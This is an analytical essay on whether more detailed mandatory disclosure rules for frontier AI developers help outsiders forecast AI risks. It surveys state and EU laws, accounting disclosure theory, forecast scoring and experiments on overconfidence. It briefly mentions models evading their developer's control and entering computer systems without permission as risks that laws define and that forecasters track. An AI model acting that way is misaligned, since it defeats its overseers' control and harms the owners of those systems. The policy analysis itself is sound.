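# Does more detailed mandatory disclosure by AI developers help outsiders forecast frontier AI risks?

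## What outsiders try to forecast and what AI developers must disclose

Mandatory disclosure rules require a company to publish information about itself or give it to a regulator. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted such rules for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The rules cover a developer's safety plans, its tests of each new model, and incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way that could have.

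Disclosure laws are meant partly to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an evidence dilemma in which governments that respond to AI too early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's law is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving public bodies a role in checking it. But evidence about today's models helps legislators plan only if it is also relevant to what later models will do. The value of these laws therefore depends partly on whether disclosure improves forecasts, and it is far from obvious that it does, or that more detailed disclosure would improve them further.

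### The forecasts, and how to score them

An outsider is anyone who forecasts without access to a developer's internal information. Outsiders include academics, journalists, amateur and professional forecasters, and legislators deciding whether to pass a stricter law. A developer's employees may know when the next training run ends and how well the unfinished model performs, while outsiders have to infer this from what the company releases.

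Most of what outsiders want to predict falls under capabilities, incidents or large-scale harm. A capability question might be whether, by the end of next year, some model will be able to break into a well-defended network without human help. An incident question might be how many times in a year models will get into computer systems they have no permission to enter. For large-scale harm, a forecaster could base a question on the definition of "catastrophic risk" in the American state laws, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Such a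 question would be harder to settle than to write, because someone would have to decide whether the model "materially" contributed.

Training compute and evaluation results matter most for capability forecasts. Training compute is the number of computing operations a developer uses to train a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, which is why legislators use it to decide whom a law covers. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, researchers might give a model a hundred programs with known security holes and count how many it exploits. The count depends on how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has and whether its safeguards are switched on, so a score reported without these details can mislead.

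Researchers can score a forecast of a quantity by its absolute error, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If an analyst expects a company to earn $2.00 a share and it earns $2.30, the error is $0.30. Accounting researchers usually divide this by the share price so that they can compare companies. At a price of $50, the error is 0.6%. Training compute grows by multiples, so it makes more sense to compare the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. A forecast that is four times too low then has the same error as one that is four times too high. Researchers also measure forecast dispersion, which is how much forecasters of the same quantity disagree. They can do this without knowing the outcome, which is appealing when outcomes are scarce, but dispersion doesn't measure accuracy, since forecasters can agree and all be wrong.

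For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two outsiders forecast whether a developer will announce this year that one of its models has reached the company's own danger threshold for biology. One says 80% and the other 60%. If the announcement comes, they score 0.04 and 0.16, so the bolder forecaster wins. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.36, and the bolder one loses by more than they would have won. Over many questions a forecaster does best by stating the probability they really believe.

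A disclosure "helps" if outsiders who have it score better on their forecasts than they would have without it. Most of the difficulty in the research arises because nobody observes how those same outsiders would have scored without the disclosure.

### What the rules require, and who sees the result

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, was the first of the three state laws. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law imposes three main duties besides incident reporting, according to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

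A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it defines the thresholds at which a capability could become catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These disclosures concern procedure, so they tell a reader what the developer promises to do at a threshold, but not necessarily how close any model is to it.

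A developer must also publish a report with each new model. Smaller frontier developers have to give only the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to get in touch. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part and other steps they took under the framework. They can put these summaries into a system card, the document that developers already publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Because only summaries are required, a developer could comply without listing its tests, giving scores or stating how many attempts the model had. The report also doesn't have to include training compute, even though the law uses it to decide who is covered.

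Third, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public never sees these summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests. This is probably the most serious gap for forecasters, since companies often use a model internally for some time before releasing it.

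New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy of California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the same public model reports and the same confidential summaries on internal use, with the summaries going to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The wording on frameworks differs slightly. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, take this to mean that New York requires more detailed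 frameworks. That reading seems right, but the bill doesn't define how much detail is enough, and a long framework can still contain no figures.

The more important difference may be a clause near the end of the New York bill that lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would further safety and transparency. New York could therefore require more granular disclosure (figures for each part of a total or summary) by regulation, without another vote in the legislature.

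Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first state law to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). The auditor may see unredacted material, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The risk summaries in Illinois model reports must also be machine-readable, so an outsider could compare twenty reports with a short program, provided that developers report comparable things, which the law doesn't require.

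In Europe, the EU's AI Act sets the obligations, and a code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to meet them. The Act's safety requirements start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, though the European AI Office can grant waivers. Signing the code is voluntary. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter; Meta declined to sign and must show compliance another way. Signatories were expected to comply from August 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later.

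A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model, but it need publish only summaries, without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. On testing, however, the code is more specific than the state laws. It says evaluators should have adequate time, and recommends at least twenty business days of access. They should also have adequate access, which may include a version of the model with few safeguards. A developer should also bring in independent evaluators for a new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. These standards affect forecasts based on the results, because a hurried test of a heavily guarded model tends to understate what the model can do.

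Two European items have no counterpart in the American laws. The technical documentation that a developer must give the AI Office on request includes the computing resources it used for training. And a framework under the code must contain the developer's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. European regulators can therefore obtain an insider's forecast, which outsiders may never see, on the kind of question that outsiders are trying to answer.

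| Item | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public, from 2028 | Regulator; public summary where necessary |
| Risk assessments of a new model, with results | Public summary | Public summary | Public summary, machine-readable | Regulator; public summary where necessary |
| Risk from internal use | Regulator only, summary | Regulator only, summary | Regulator only, summary | No separate summary |
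| Yearly compliance audit | Not required | Not required | Public with redactions, from 2028 | Not required |
| Training compute | Not required | Not required | Not required | Regulator, on request |
| Developer's forecast of its own models' risk tier | Not required | Not required | Not required | Regulator; any public version is a summary |

The state laws let developers redact what they publish for several reasons, including trade secrets and security. All four sets of rules also require developers to report incidents to regulators, although the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of the European duty uncertain.

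In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, is less satisfied, because developers write most of the disclosures themselves. Moses thinks developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats, and wants the law to make them accept more independent evaluators. If Moses is right, bias is a bigger problem than lack of detail, because breaking a biased estimate into parts leaves the parts biased. California may move toward outside evaluation. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight and baseline safety standards on November 18, but this is still only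 a proposal.

### One disclosure at three levels of detail

Compute illustrates what finer detail would mean. A hypothetical developer's computers perform 4 × 10^27 operations in a year, for all purposes combined.

At the coarsest level, the developer discloses only that its compute is above some threshold, say 10^26 operations, when the actual figure is forty times that. The state laws work at this level, though they apply the threshold to a single model and not to the whole company. If a law covers a developer, outsiders can infer that one of its models has passed, or will pass, 10^26 operations, but not whether the developer exceeded the threshold slightly or by a factor of fifty.

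At the next level, the developer discloses the actual figure, so an outsider can track growth. If the figure rises from 4 × 10^27 to 8 × 10^27 in a year, the company's computing has doubled, and the outsider can extend the trend or argue why it will change.

The most granular version splits the figure between training new models, serving customers and internal research. Here are two ways in which the same doubling could come about, in units of 10^27 operations (the numbers are invented):

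| Use | Year 1 | Year 2, popular product | Year 2, bigger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Serving customers | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Internal research | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 8 |

In the first case, the company has found more customers for models much like last year's. In the second, it has tripled its training and doubled its research, so a large jump in capability is more likely. Someone who sees only the total has to make the same forecast in both cases.

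The split is harder to report consistently than the total because someone must classify each use of computing. For example, when a developer uses a model that already serves customers to write practice problems for its successor, that computing could reasonably count as training or as research. Two honest companies might classify it differently, and a company that wanted to look unthreatening would have some room to choose the classification that helped.

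Other disclosures can also vary in detail. A developer reporting an evaluation could state only that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold, give the overall score, or give the score on each task and the number of attempts. A regulator reporting incidents could publish a yearly count, a count by type, or an account of each event and its cause. Ziosi and the Carnegie co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks and how to triage incident information among the decisions California faces early in implementation.

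### Why accounting is the comparison

No one has yet scored outsiders' forecasts of AI risks before and after a rule demanded more detailed disclosure, a test that would settle whether such rules help. Researchers have run this kind of test in accounting. Listed companies must publish their earnings, and for decades regulators have also made them break the figures down by segment, meaning a part of the company such as a product line. Databases store financial analysts' forecasts of those earnings, so researchers can score the forecasts once a company reports its results. When a rule such as the American segment standard of 1997 changed how much detail companies had to report, researchers could compare thousands of scored forecasts from before and after the change, both for companies whose reports became more detailed and for companies whose reports stayed the same.

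AI has nothing close to this. But accounting differs from AI in at least four ways that affect how much of the accounting evidence applies to AI.

Financial analysts work from annual statements that an independent accountant has checked, and misstating them can end careers. AI developers write their own reports, though they face some legal penalties for false statements. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and a large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Illinois audits will help from 2028, but the auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports, not to certify that a test score or a compute figure is correct.

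Accounting also has common definitions. Revenue means roughly the same thing at two American companies because detailed rules define it, though companies have some freedom in how they divide their business into segments. In AI, by contrast, governments still disagree on key definitions and on scope, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026. The EU and the American states set different compute thresholds, and the EU code covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws leave out. No law makes developers run the same evaluations, so two system cards can each report a result on cyberattacks from completely different tests. As a modest step, from 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and consider whether people other than the developer could verify whom it covers.

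Forecasts are easier to check when outcomes are frequent. American listed companies report every quarter, so an analyst's mistakes show up within months. New AI models also come out often, so forecasts of their test scores can soon be checked. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophic incident is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 5%. On average, their Brier scores would differ by only 0.0016 a year, and it would take about a hundred years of independent outcomes for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. If a catastrophe happened in the first decade, the forecaster who said 5% would have the better score at the end of that decade. No realistic record could show directly that a disclosure rule had improved such forecasts. The accounting evidence therefore applies most directly to forecasts of capabilities, and perhaps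 of common incidents. For large-scale harm, one has to argue indirectly, from better forecasts of the steps that lead to it.

The last difference is the number of firms. Thousands of companies report under the accounting rules, and a researcher can find hundreds that a new rule affected and hundreds that it didn't. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and there is no obvious group to compare them with. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will deploy their advanced models in those states and across the country. Once a company posts its framework on its website, forecasters everywhere can read it, so a researcher can't compare informed outsiders in California with uninformed ones in Texas. If forecasts improve after 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the disclosures helped or whether forecasters learned from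 another year of models.

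## What theory predicts when disclosure becomes more detailed

In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is more informative than a second, meaning that no rational decision maker would rather have the second (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022, *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*).

A detailed report is easy to compare with its own summary, because the extra detail can't make an ideal forecaster less accurate on average. Someone who knows how much computing a developer uses to serve customers and how much it uses for research can add the two figures to get the total. They can therefore make the same forecast as someone who knows only the total, or a better one if the breakdown helps.

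More detailed disclosure can make a particular forecast worse even if it improves forecasts on average. Suppose an outsider gives a 50% chance that a developer will announce that a model has reached its danger threshold. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the announcement comes (lower is better). The developer then publishes a test result of a kind that points in the right direction 80% of the time, and the outsider changes the forecast to 80% or 20%. The new forecast scores 0.04 if the result pointed the right way and 0.64 if it didn't, for an average of 0.16. One time in five, the outsider would have scored better without reading the disclosure, so a few bad forecasts after a new rule are weak evidence against the rule.

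For a forecast of a quantity θ, the general version is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = E[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid s)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[\theta \mid s])$$

The left side is the expected squared error of the best forecast without the disclosure *s*. The first term on the right is the expected squared error of the best forecast with *s*, and the second term measures how much *s* moves the forecast. The second term is also an ideal forecaster's gain in accuracy, so a disclosure that never changes the forecast can't improve it.

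*Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) points out that Blackwell's theorem applies to people who maximize expected utility and know how the signal depends on the truth. Outsiders often don't know this about AI evaluations. If the outsider above thinks the test is right 95% of the time when it is really right 60% of the time, their average score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 they would get by ignoring the test. Details about how a developer ran a test may therefore help outsiders more than extra test scores.

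The theorem also holds other things fixed that a disclosure rule can change, starting with what companies choose to reveal.

### What companies withhold when they have a choice

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia published a model of how a company chooses whether to disclose information, which Smith simplifies in a Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. In the simplified version, a company knows its own value, but investors know only that the value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The company can disclose the value truthfully or stay silent, and it wants the highest possible share price. Investors pay what they expect the company to be worth.

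If disclosure is free, companies with bad news end up disclosing too. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and only those worth more than 0.8 disclose. The rest are worth 0.4 on average, so investors pay 0.4 for each of them, and a company worth 0.7 would do better to disclose. Once every company worth more than 0.4 discloses, the price of the rest falls to 0.2, which leads more of them to disclose, and this continues until all but the least valuable have done so. Economists call this unravelling.

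Now let disclosure cost the company an amount *c*, perhaps because rivals learn something useful. Let *T* be the value at which a company doesn't mind whether it speaks. By disclosing, it gets *T* − *c*. By staying silent, it gets the average value of all the silent companies, which lie between 0 and *T*, so it gets *T*/2. Setting the two equal gives

$$T - c = \frac{T}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = 2c$$

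If *c* is 0.2, companies worth less than 0.4 don't disclose, and investors price them at 0.2. A company worth 0.5 discloses because it would be left with 0.3 after paying *c*, which is more than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. A company worth 0.3 would be left with only 0.1, so it doesn't disclose. Once *c* reaches 0.5, no company discloses.

Outsiders can draw conclusions from a company's silence, which limits how much they lose from this. With no disclosure at all, their expected squared error is 1/12, or 0.083. With voluntary disclosure at a cost of 0.2, they know the exact value of 60% of companies and know that the rest lie below 0.4. This reduces the expected squared error to 0.0053, about 6% of the error without disclosure. At a cost of c, the fraction of the error that remains is (2c)³, so at a cost of 0.4 it is 51%. In this model, a mandate adds much only where disclosure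 is costly for companies, which is also where they have the most reason to evade it.

Outsiders can draw this inference from silence only if they know what a silent company would be hiding, which in Verrecchia's model is always bad news. A frontier developer's silence is harder to interpret, since the developer may want investors to think its models are strong and regulators to think they are harmless, while telling rivals nothing. Smith suggests that the most important condition may be whether a company's good news is also good news for its competitors. Companies tend to hide strong demand for a type of product they share with competitors, because the news would encourage those competitors to expand, but they tend to announce a technical lead because it would discourage them. Smith also describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which companies disclose only middling values, because very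 good news would provoke someone else to harm them.

Verrecchia (2001) warns in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of this literature, that the literature's results are highly sensitive to modelling assumptions. Competition encourages disclosure in some theoretical models and discourages it in others. So theory doesn't settle whether a developer's silence about a hacking test means that its AI model did alarmingly well or embarrassingly badly. Outsiders who can't tell which have little reason to change their forecasts.

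Outsiders must also know that the company has something to disclose. In a variant that Ronald Dye published in 1985, some companies have no information and can't prove it. Suppose half of them are in this position and disclosure is free. The silent group now includes companies of average value that simply have nothing to report, which raises the price of silence. Solving for the new threshold gives

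$$T^2 + 2T - 1 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \approx 0.41$$

so informed companies worth less than about 0.41 can hide among the uninformed ones. Similarly, a developer that reports no score on a biology test may have disliked the score or may never have run the test. A rule that made developers list every test they ran, even without the scores, would remove this ambiguity at probably little commercial cost. The obvious risk is that developers would run fewer tests, so a list would work better alongside a minimum set of tests that everyone has to run.

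### How a mandate moves the choice into wording and classification

Even when disclosure is mandatory, companies can break the law and stay silent. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that companies under a duty to disclose still weigh the costs and benefits of complying. Franke and Simons (2023) model an imperfectly enforced rule that requires disclosure only from companies below a set value. In their model, low-value companies comply, high-value companies disclose voluntarily to set themselves apart, and those in the middle stay silent. If AI developers behaved the same way, outsiders would learn about serious incidents and spotless records, but much less about anything in between.

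A company can also comply vaguely. Verrecchia's survey gives the example of a manager who expects earnings of exactly $1 a share and says, truthfully, that they will be at least $1. If investors assume the lowest figure consistent with the statement, the manager gains nothing by being vague. But this works only if everyone knows that the manager wants to look profitable. When a developer says a model passed 10^26 operations, readers can't safely assume the lowest figure, because a developer's motives are mixed. Verrecchia cites a result by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty that limiting a manager's freedom to be vague may increase the information that reaches investors, which is an argument for requiring actual figures.

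Even when a rule requires actual figures, a developer's choice of categories can cancel the benefit of the detail. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of computing for customers and 40 for research, including training. Customer use has been growing 1.5-fold a year and research threefold, so last year's figures were 40 and 13.3. An outsider who sees only the totals, 53.3 and then 100, calculates 1.875-fold growth and predicts 187.5 for next year. One who sees the two categories predicts 90 plus 120, or 210. If both trends continue, the second forecast is right and the first is 11% too low.

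Now suppose the developer labels 15 of this year's research units as customer use.

| | Last year | This year, correct labels | Forecast from parts | This year, 15 units relabelled | Forecast from parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 40 | 60 | 90 | 75 | 140.6 |
| Research | 13.3 | 40 | 120 | 25 | 46.9 |
| Total | 53.3 | 100 | 210 | 100 | 187.5 |

Both relabelled parts seem to have grown 1.875-fold, so the forecast of the total falls back to 187.5 and the detail no longer improves it. The forecast of research computing, which matters more for future capabilities, is much worse, at 46.9 when the true figure will be 120. An auditor who checked only the reported total would find nothing wrong, because that total is still accurate.

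An error does less damage if it is the same each year. If the developer had also counted the same fraction of research as customer use last year, the reported figures would have been 45 and 8.3, and the forecast from the parts would be 200, which keeps more than half of the improvement. So a disclosure rule should keep its definitions the same from year to year and, when they change, require companies to restate the earlier figures.

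Correct labels don't guarantee a better forecast either. When parts grow at different rates, extending each part's trend always gives a higher forecast than extending the total's, because the fastest-growing part makes up a larger share each year. The higher forecast is better only if the fast growth lasts. In the example, the forecast from the total is closer if research growth slows from threefold to below about 2.7-fold. Blackwell's ideal forecaster would know how long such growth usually lasts and adjust for it. Someone extending trends from a few years of data may not, so detailed disclosures could make their forecasts systematically too high.

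### Public disclosure and private research

Outsiders also do their own research, and a disclosure rule can change how much they do. Verrecchia notes that expecting a public disclosure changes investors' incentives to gather information privately, which affects how prices and trading respond to the disclosure.

Public information may replace private research. The quality of information can be measured by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and the precisions of independent sources add up. For example, a forecaster might start with a precision of 1, and so an error variance of 1. A month of independent research would add another 1, raising the precision to 2 and cutting the variance to 0.50. The research is worth doing if the forecaster values that month of time at less than the 0.50 reduction in variance, say at 0.30.

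Then a developer starts publishing a figure with a precision of 0.9. Without any research, the forecaster's variance is now 1/1.9, or 0.53. Research would lower it to 0.34, but that gain of 0.18 no longer justifies the effort, so they stop. Their forecast is now slightly worse than before the disclosure. This is consistent with Blackwell, because the forecaster is better off once we count the month they saved. But a legislator who relies on the forecast is worse off, because it is less accurate and the saved month benefits only the forecaster.

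The loss is bigger when people combine forecasts. If ten forecasters share starting knowledge and each do independent research, their combined forecast has a precision of 11, or a variance of 0.09. If all ten instead rely on the developer's figure, they have nothing independent to combine, and the variance is 0.53, almost six times as large. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) makes the underlying point that averaging across many people tends to cancel the errors in their private information, but not an error in public information.

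Disclosure can also encourage outsiders to do their own research. A trader who discovers that a company is doing badly may have to wait years for others to notice. If the company must report next month, the trader can profit within weeks, so investigating the company becomes more attractive. Mandatory disclosure gives AI forecasters a similar incentive. Few people will work hard to predict how much computing power a developer uses for research if nobody will ever learn the answer, and a yearly disclosure would reveal it.

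Which effect is larger probably depends on what is disclosed. A published compute total would be a direct substitute for outsiders' own estimates. Test scores for each task would be more likely to give outsiders something to investigate, such as why a model failed at one step of a cyberattack or whether it still fails with better tools.

### When forecasters want to agree with each other

In Blackwell's setting the forecaster cares only about the truth. Morris and Shin consider people who also want to be close to what others say. Each person *i* has a private signal $x_i$ with precision β, and everyone sees a public signal *y* with precision α. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight that people put on matching each other. Each person then ends up choosing

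$$a_i = \frac{\alpha y + (1-r)\beta x_i}{\alpha + (1-r)\beta}$$

If *r* is 0, people weight the signals by their precision, which makes their estimates as accurate as possible. As *r* rises, they give more weight to the public signal. With equally precise signals and *r* = 3/4, they give the public signal a weight of 80%, although 50% would be most accurate. This is rational because everyone has seen the public signal, so it is a better guide than private information to what other people will say.

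The effect on accuracy can be perverse. This table gives the expected squared error for *r* = 3/4, with private precision fixed at 1:

| Precision of public signal | Error when people want to match | Error when people want only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

A poor public signal raises the error by a third. The public signal must be half as precise as private information before people do as well as they did with no public signal.

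The economist Lars Svensson thought that readers had drawn the wrong lesson from this. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that a small improvement in public information does harm only if

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} < (2r-1)(1-r)$$

The right side is at most 1/8, and it is positive only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. So harm is possible only if people care more about matching each other than about being right, and the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as one person's private information. Svensson considered this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on collecting and analyzing data than any private forecaster. Frontier developers have a similar advantage over outsiders in information about their own models but, unlike a central bank, they may want the public to believe something false.

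Morris, Shin and Tong, in their reply *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but raised the separate problem that public and private information may share the same errors. In their example, a central bank can publish either its best estimate, which relies partly on conventional wisdom that everyone else shares, or a noisier estimate that doesn't rely on it. With one natural choice of numbers and *r* = 1/2, the best estimate has half the error variance of the noisier one, yet publishing it leaves people with an expected squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 if the bank publishes the noisier one. This problem seems more relevant to AI. If developers and outsiders judge models by the same popular benchmarks, a system card full of those scores may mostly repeat an error that outsiders have already made.

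James and Lawler (2007) found in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger when the central bank can also act on the economy directly. This result may matter to a regulator deciding whether to publish data or act on it privately, but it is less relevant to whether publication improves forecasts.

The objection applies to forecasting only if outsiders want to match each other's forecasts. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, confirm in a more general model that a matching motive makes people more sensitive to public information. A forecaster whose reward depends only on an average Brier score has no such motive, but a policy analyst who would rather be wrong with everyone else than wrong alone does. Contests with a single prize may create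 the opposite problem because entrants gain by standing out, and Morris and Shin find that people who want to differ from each other put too much weight on their private information. Anyone testing whether disclosure helps should therefore pay forecasters for accuracy and collect their answers before they see each other's.

### Limited attention

An ideal forecaster can ignore useless detail, but a real one may have to read it to find out that it is useless. Suppose a report contains four figures, only one of which matters for a given question, and an outsider has time to study two without knowing which to pick. They find the right one half the time. If a new rule adds sixteen irrelevant figures, for a total of twenty, they find it one time in ten. Their forecast gets worse on average even though the report still contains every original figure. Experiments are needed to tell whether people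 really suffer from this kind of overload.

Theory suggests that differences in readers' ability to process information matter, as well as their total reading time. Pagano's *Financial Disclosure and Market Transparency* models a market in which some investors process information poorly, while speculators process it well and trade on that advantage. If the speculators hold back from trading after a disclosure, the less skilled investors do too, and the price falls. Companies in this model therefore have a reason to oppose disclosure other than its effect on competitors.

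The easiest way to keep detailed AI disclosures usable is to start them with a short summary and put the figures in a standard, machine-readable form, as Illinois requires for risk summaries. A few specialists can then process the detail, and everyone else can read their analyses. But if everyone relies on the same few specialists, they will also share those specialists' mistakes.

### Why outsiders can't test disclosure on catastrophes

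Each of these effects could help or hurt in practice, so answering the question requires data. Catastrophes are too rare to provide it. Finding out whether a forecast of 1% or 5% is more accurate would take about a hundred years, and comparing closer forecasts would take longer.

Suppose the true chance is still 1% a year, but the mistaken forecaster, who lacks some disclosure, says 3%. In a year without a catastrophe, the better forecaster's Brier score is ahead by 0.0008. In a year with one, it is behind by 0.0392, which wipes out the lead from 49 quiet years. For a true probability *p* and a mistaken forecast *q*, the average lead per case is (*q* − *p*)², and its standard deviation is

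$$2\,|q-p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The standard error over *n* independent cases is this figure divided by √*n*. For the expected lead to reach two standard errors, a researcher needs

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}$$

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.03, that is 396, or about 400 cases. Even then, the lead in an actual sample would fall short of two standard errors roughly half the time. Counting five developers separately would cut the wait from 400 years to 80, but their cases wouldn't be independent, because developers use similar methods and their models may share the same weaknesses. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would require more cases by the same standard, about 580.

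Forecasts of common events are much easier to test. If an event has a 20% chance and someone says 60%, which is also three times too high, 16 independent cases are enough to detect the error. Researchers should therefore judge disclosure first on outcomes that can be observed often: scores on the next round of evaluations, growth in training compute, release dates, and counts of less serious incidents. If more detailed disclosure doesn't improve these forecasts, there is little reason to trust it to improve forecasts of catastrophes.

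Forecasting these outcomes well would only partly help outsiders forecast catastrophic risk. The chance of a catastrophe depends on whether a model has a dangerous capability, whether someone tries to use it, and whether the safeguards fail. Suppose outsiders can estimate the chance of the capability to within a factor of two, but the chance that someone then tries to use it and the safeguards fail only to within a factor of ten. If the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about eleven. Perfect disclosure about capabilities would reduce that only to ten, so information about attempted misuse and failed safeguards could improve the forecast far more.

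## Experiments that give forecasters more information

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people predict better when they know more. They usually show people a few facts, ask for a prediction, then show them more facts and ask again.

Extra information can change a forecast, make it more accurate, or only make the forecaster more confident. Researchers can detect a change by asking the same question before and after they provide the information. To measure accuracy, they need to know the outcome, and to detect overconfidence, they also need forecasters to say how sure they are. Experiments on sport and world politics have measured all three. Most studies of AI risk have had no outcome to score forecasts against, so they can show that a disclosure would change forecasts but not that it would make them more accurate.

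### Racehorses and football

The psychologist Paul Slovic described the best-known of these experiments to a meeting of finance researchers in 1973 (Slovic, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*). The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for CIA analysts, explains the design. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse, such as the weight it would carry and the days since its last race. Each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most want. The researchers then gave each handicapper his chosen facts for 40 past races, with nothing to identify the horses. With each set of facts, the handicappers ranked the top five horses and said how confident they were.

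*Additional information*, an online textbook chapter on decision-making, describes an experiment in which eight handicappers predicted the winners of horse races. With five facts per horse, they were right 17% of the time and expected to be right 19% of the time. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time. Their accuracy was still 17% with ten facts and with forty, and no better with twenty, but they expected to be right 24% of the time with ten facts and more than 30% with forty. Three handicappers got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident.

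The Brier score shows what this confidence cost. If someone states the same confidence *c* for every race and is right a fraction *a* of the time, their average score is

$$a(1-a) + (c-a)^2$$

The second term is the penalty for misjudging one's own accuracy. If each average applied to every race, the handicappers would have scored about 0.142 with five facts and at least 0.158 with forty. The extra facts therefore made their forecasts about 12% worse, even though the handicappers picked just as many winners.

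The handicappers also became less consistent. In an extract from the talk that Big Al (2020) posted in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic reports that when they judged the same race a second time, they changed their rankings more often if they had more information. Forecasters who answer the same question differently each time add noise to their forecasts, and longer reports apparently make this more likely.

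The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest improvement. Eight people each predicted 40 races at each level of information, making 320 predictions per level, so the sampling error on the 17% is at least two percentage points.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one, people who knew college football well predicted the winners of unnamed games from team statistics. They started with six statistics for each team and received six more at a time until they had thirty. Accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while average confidence rose from 68% to 79%, according to Art Markman's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (The Health Care Blog, 2011).

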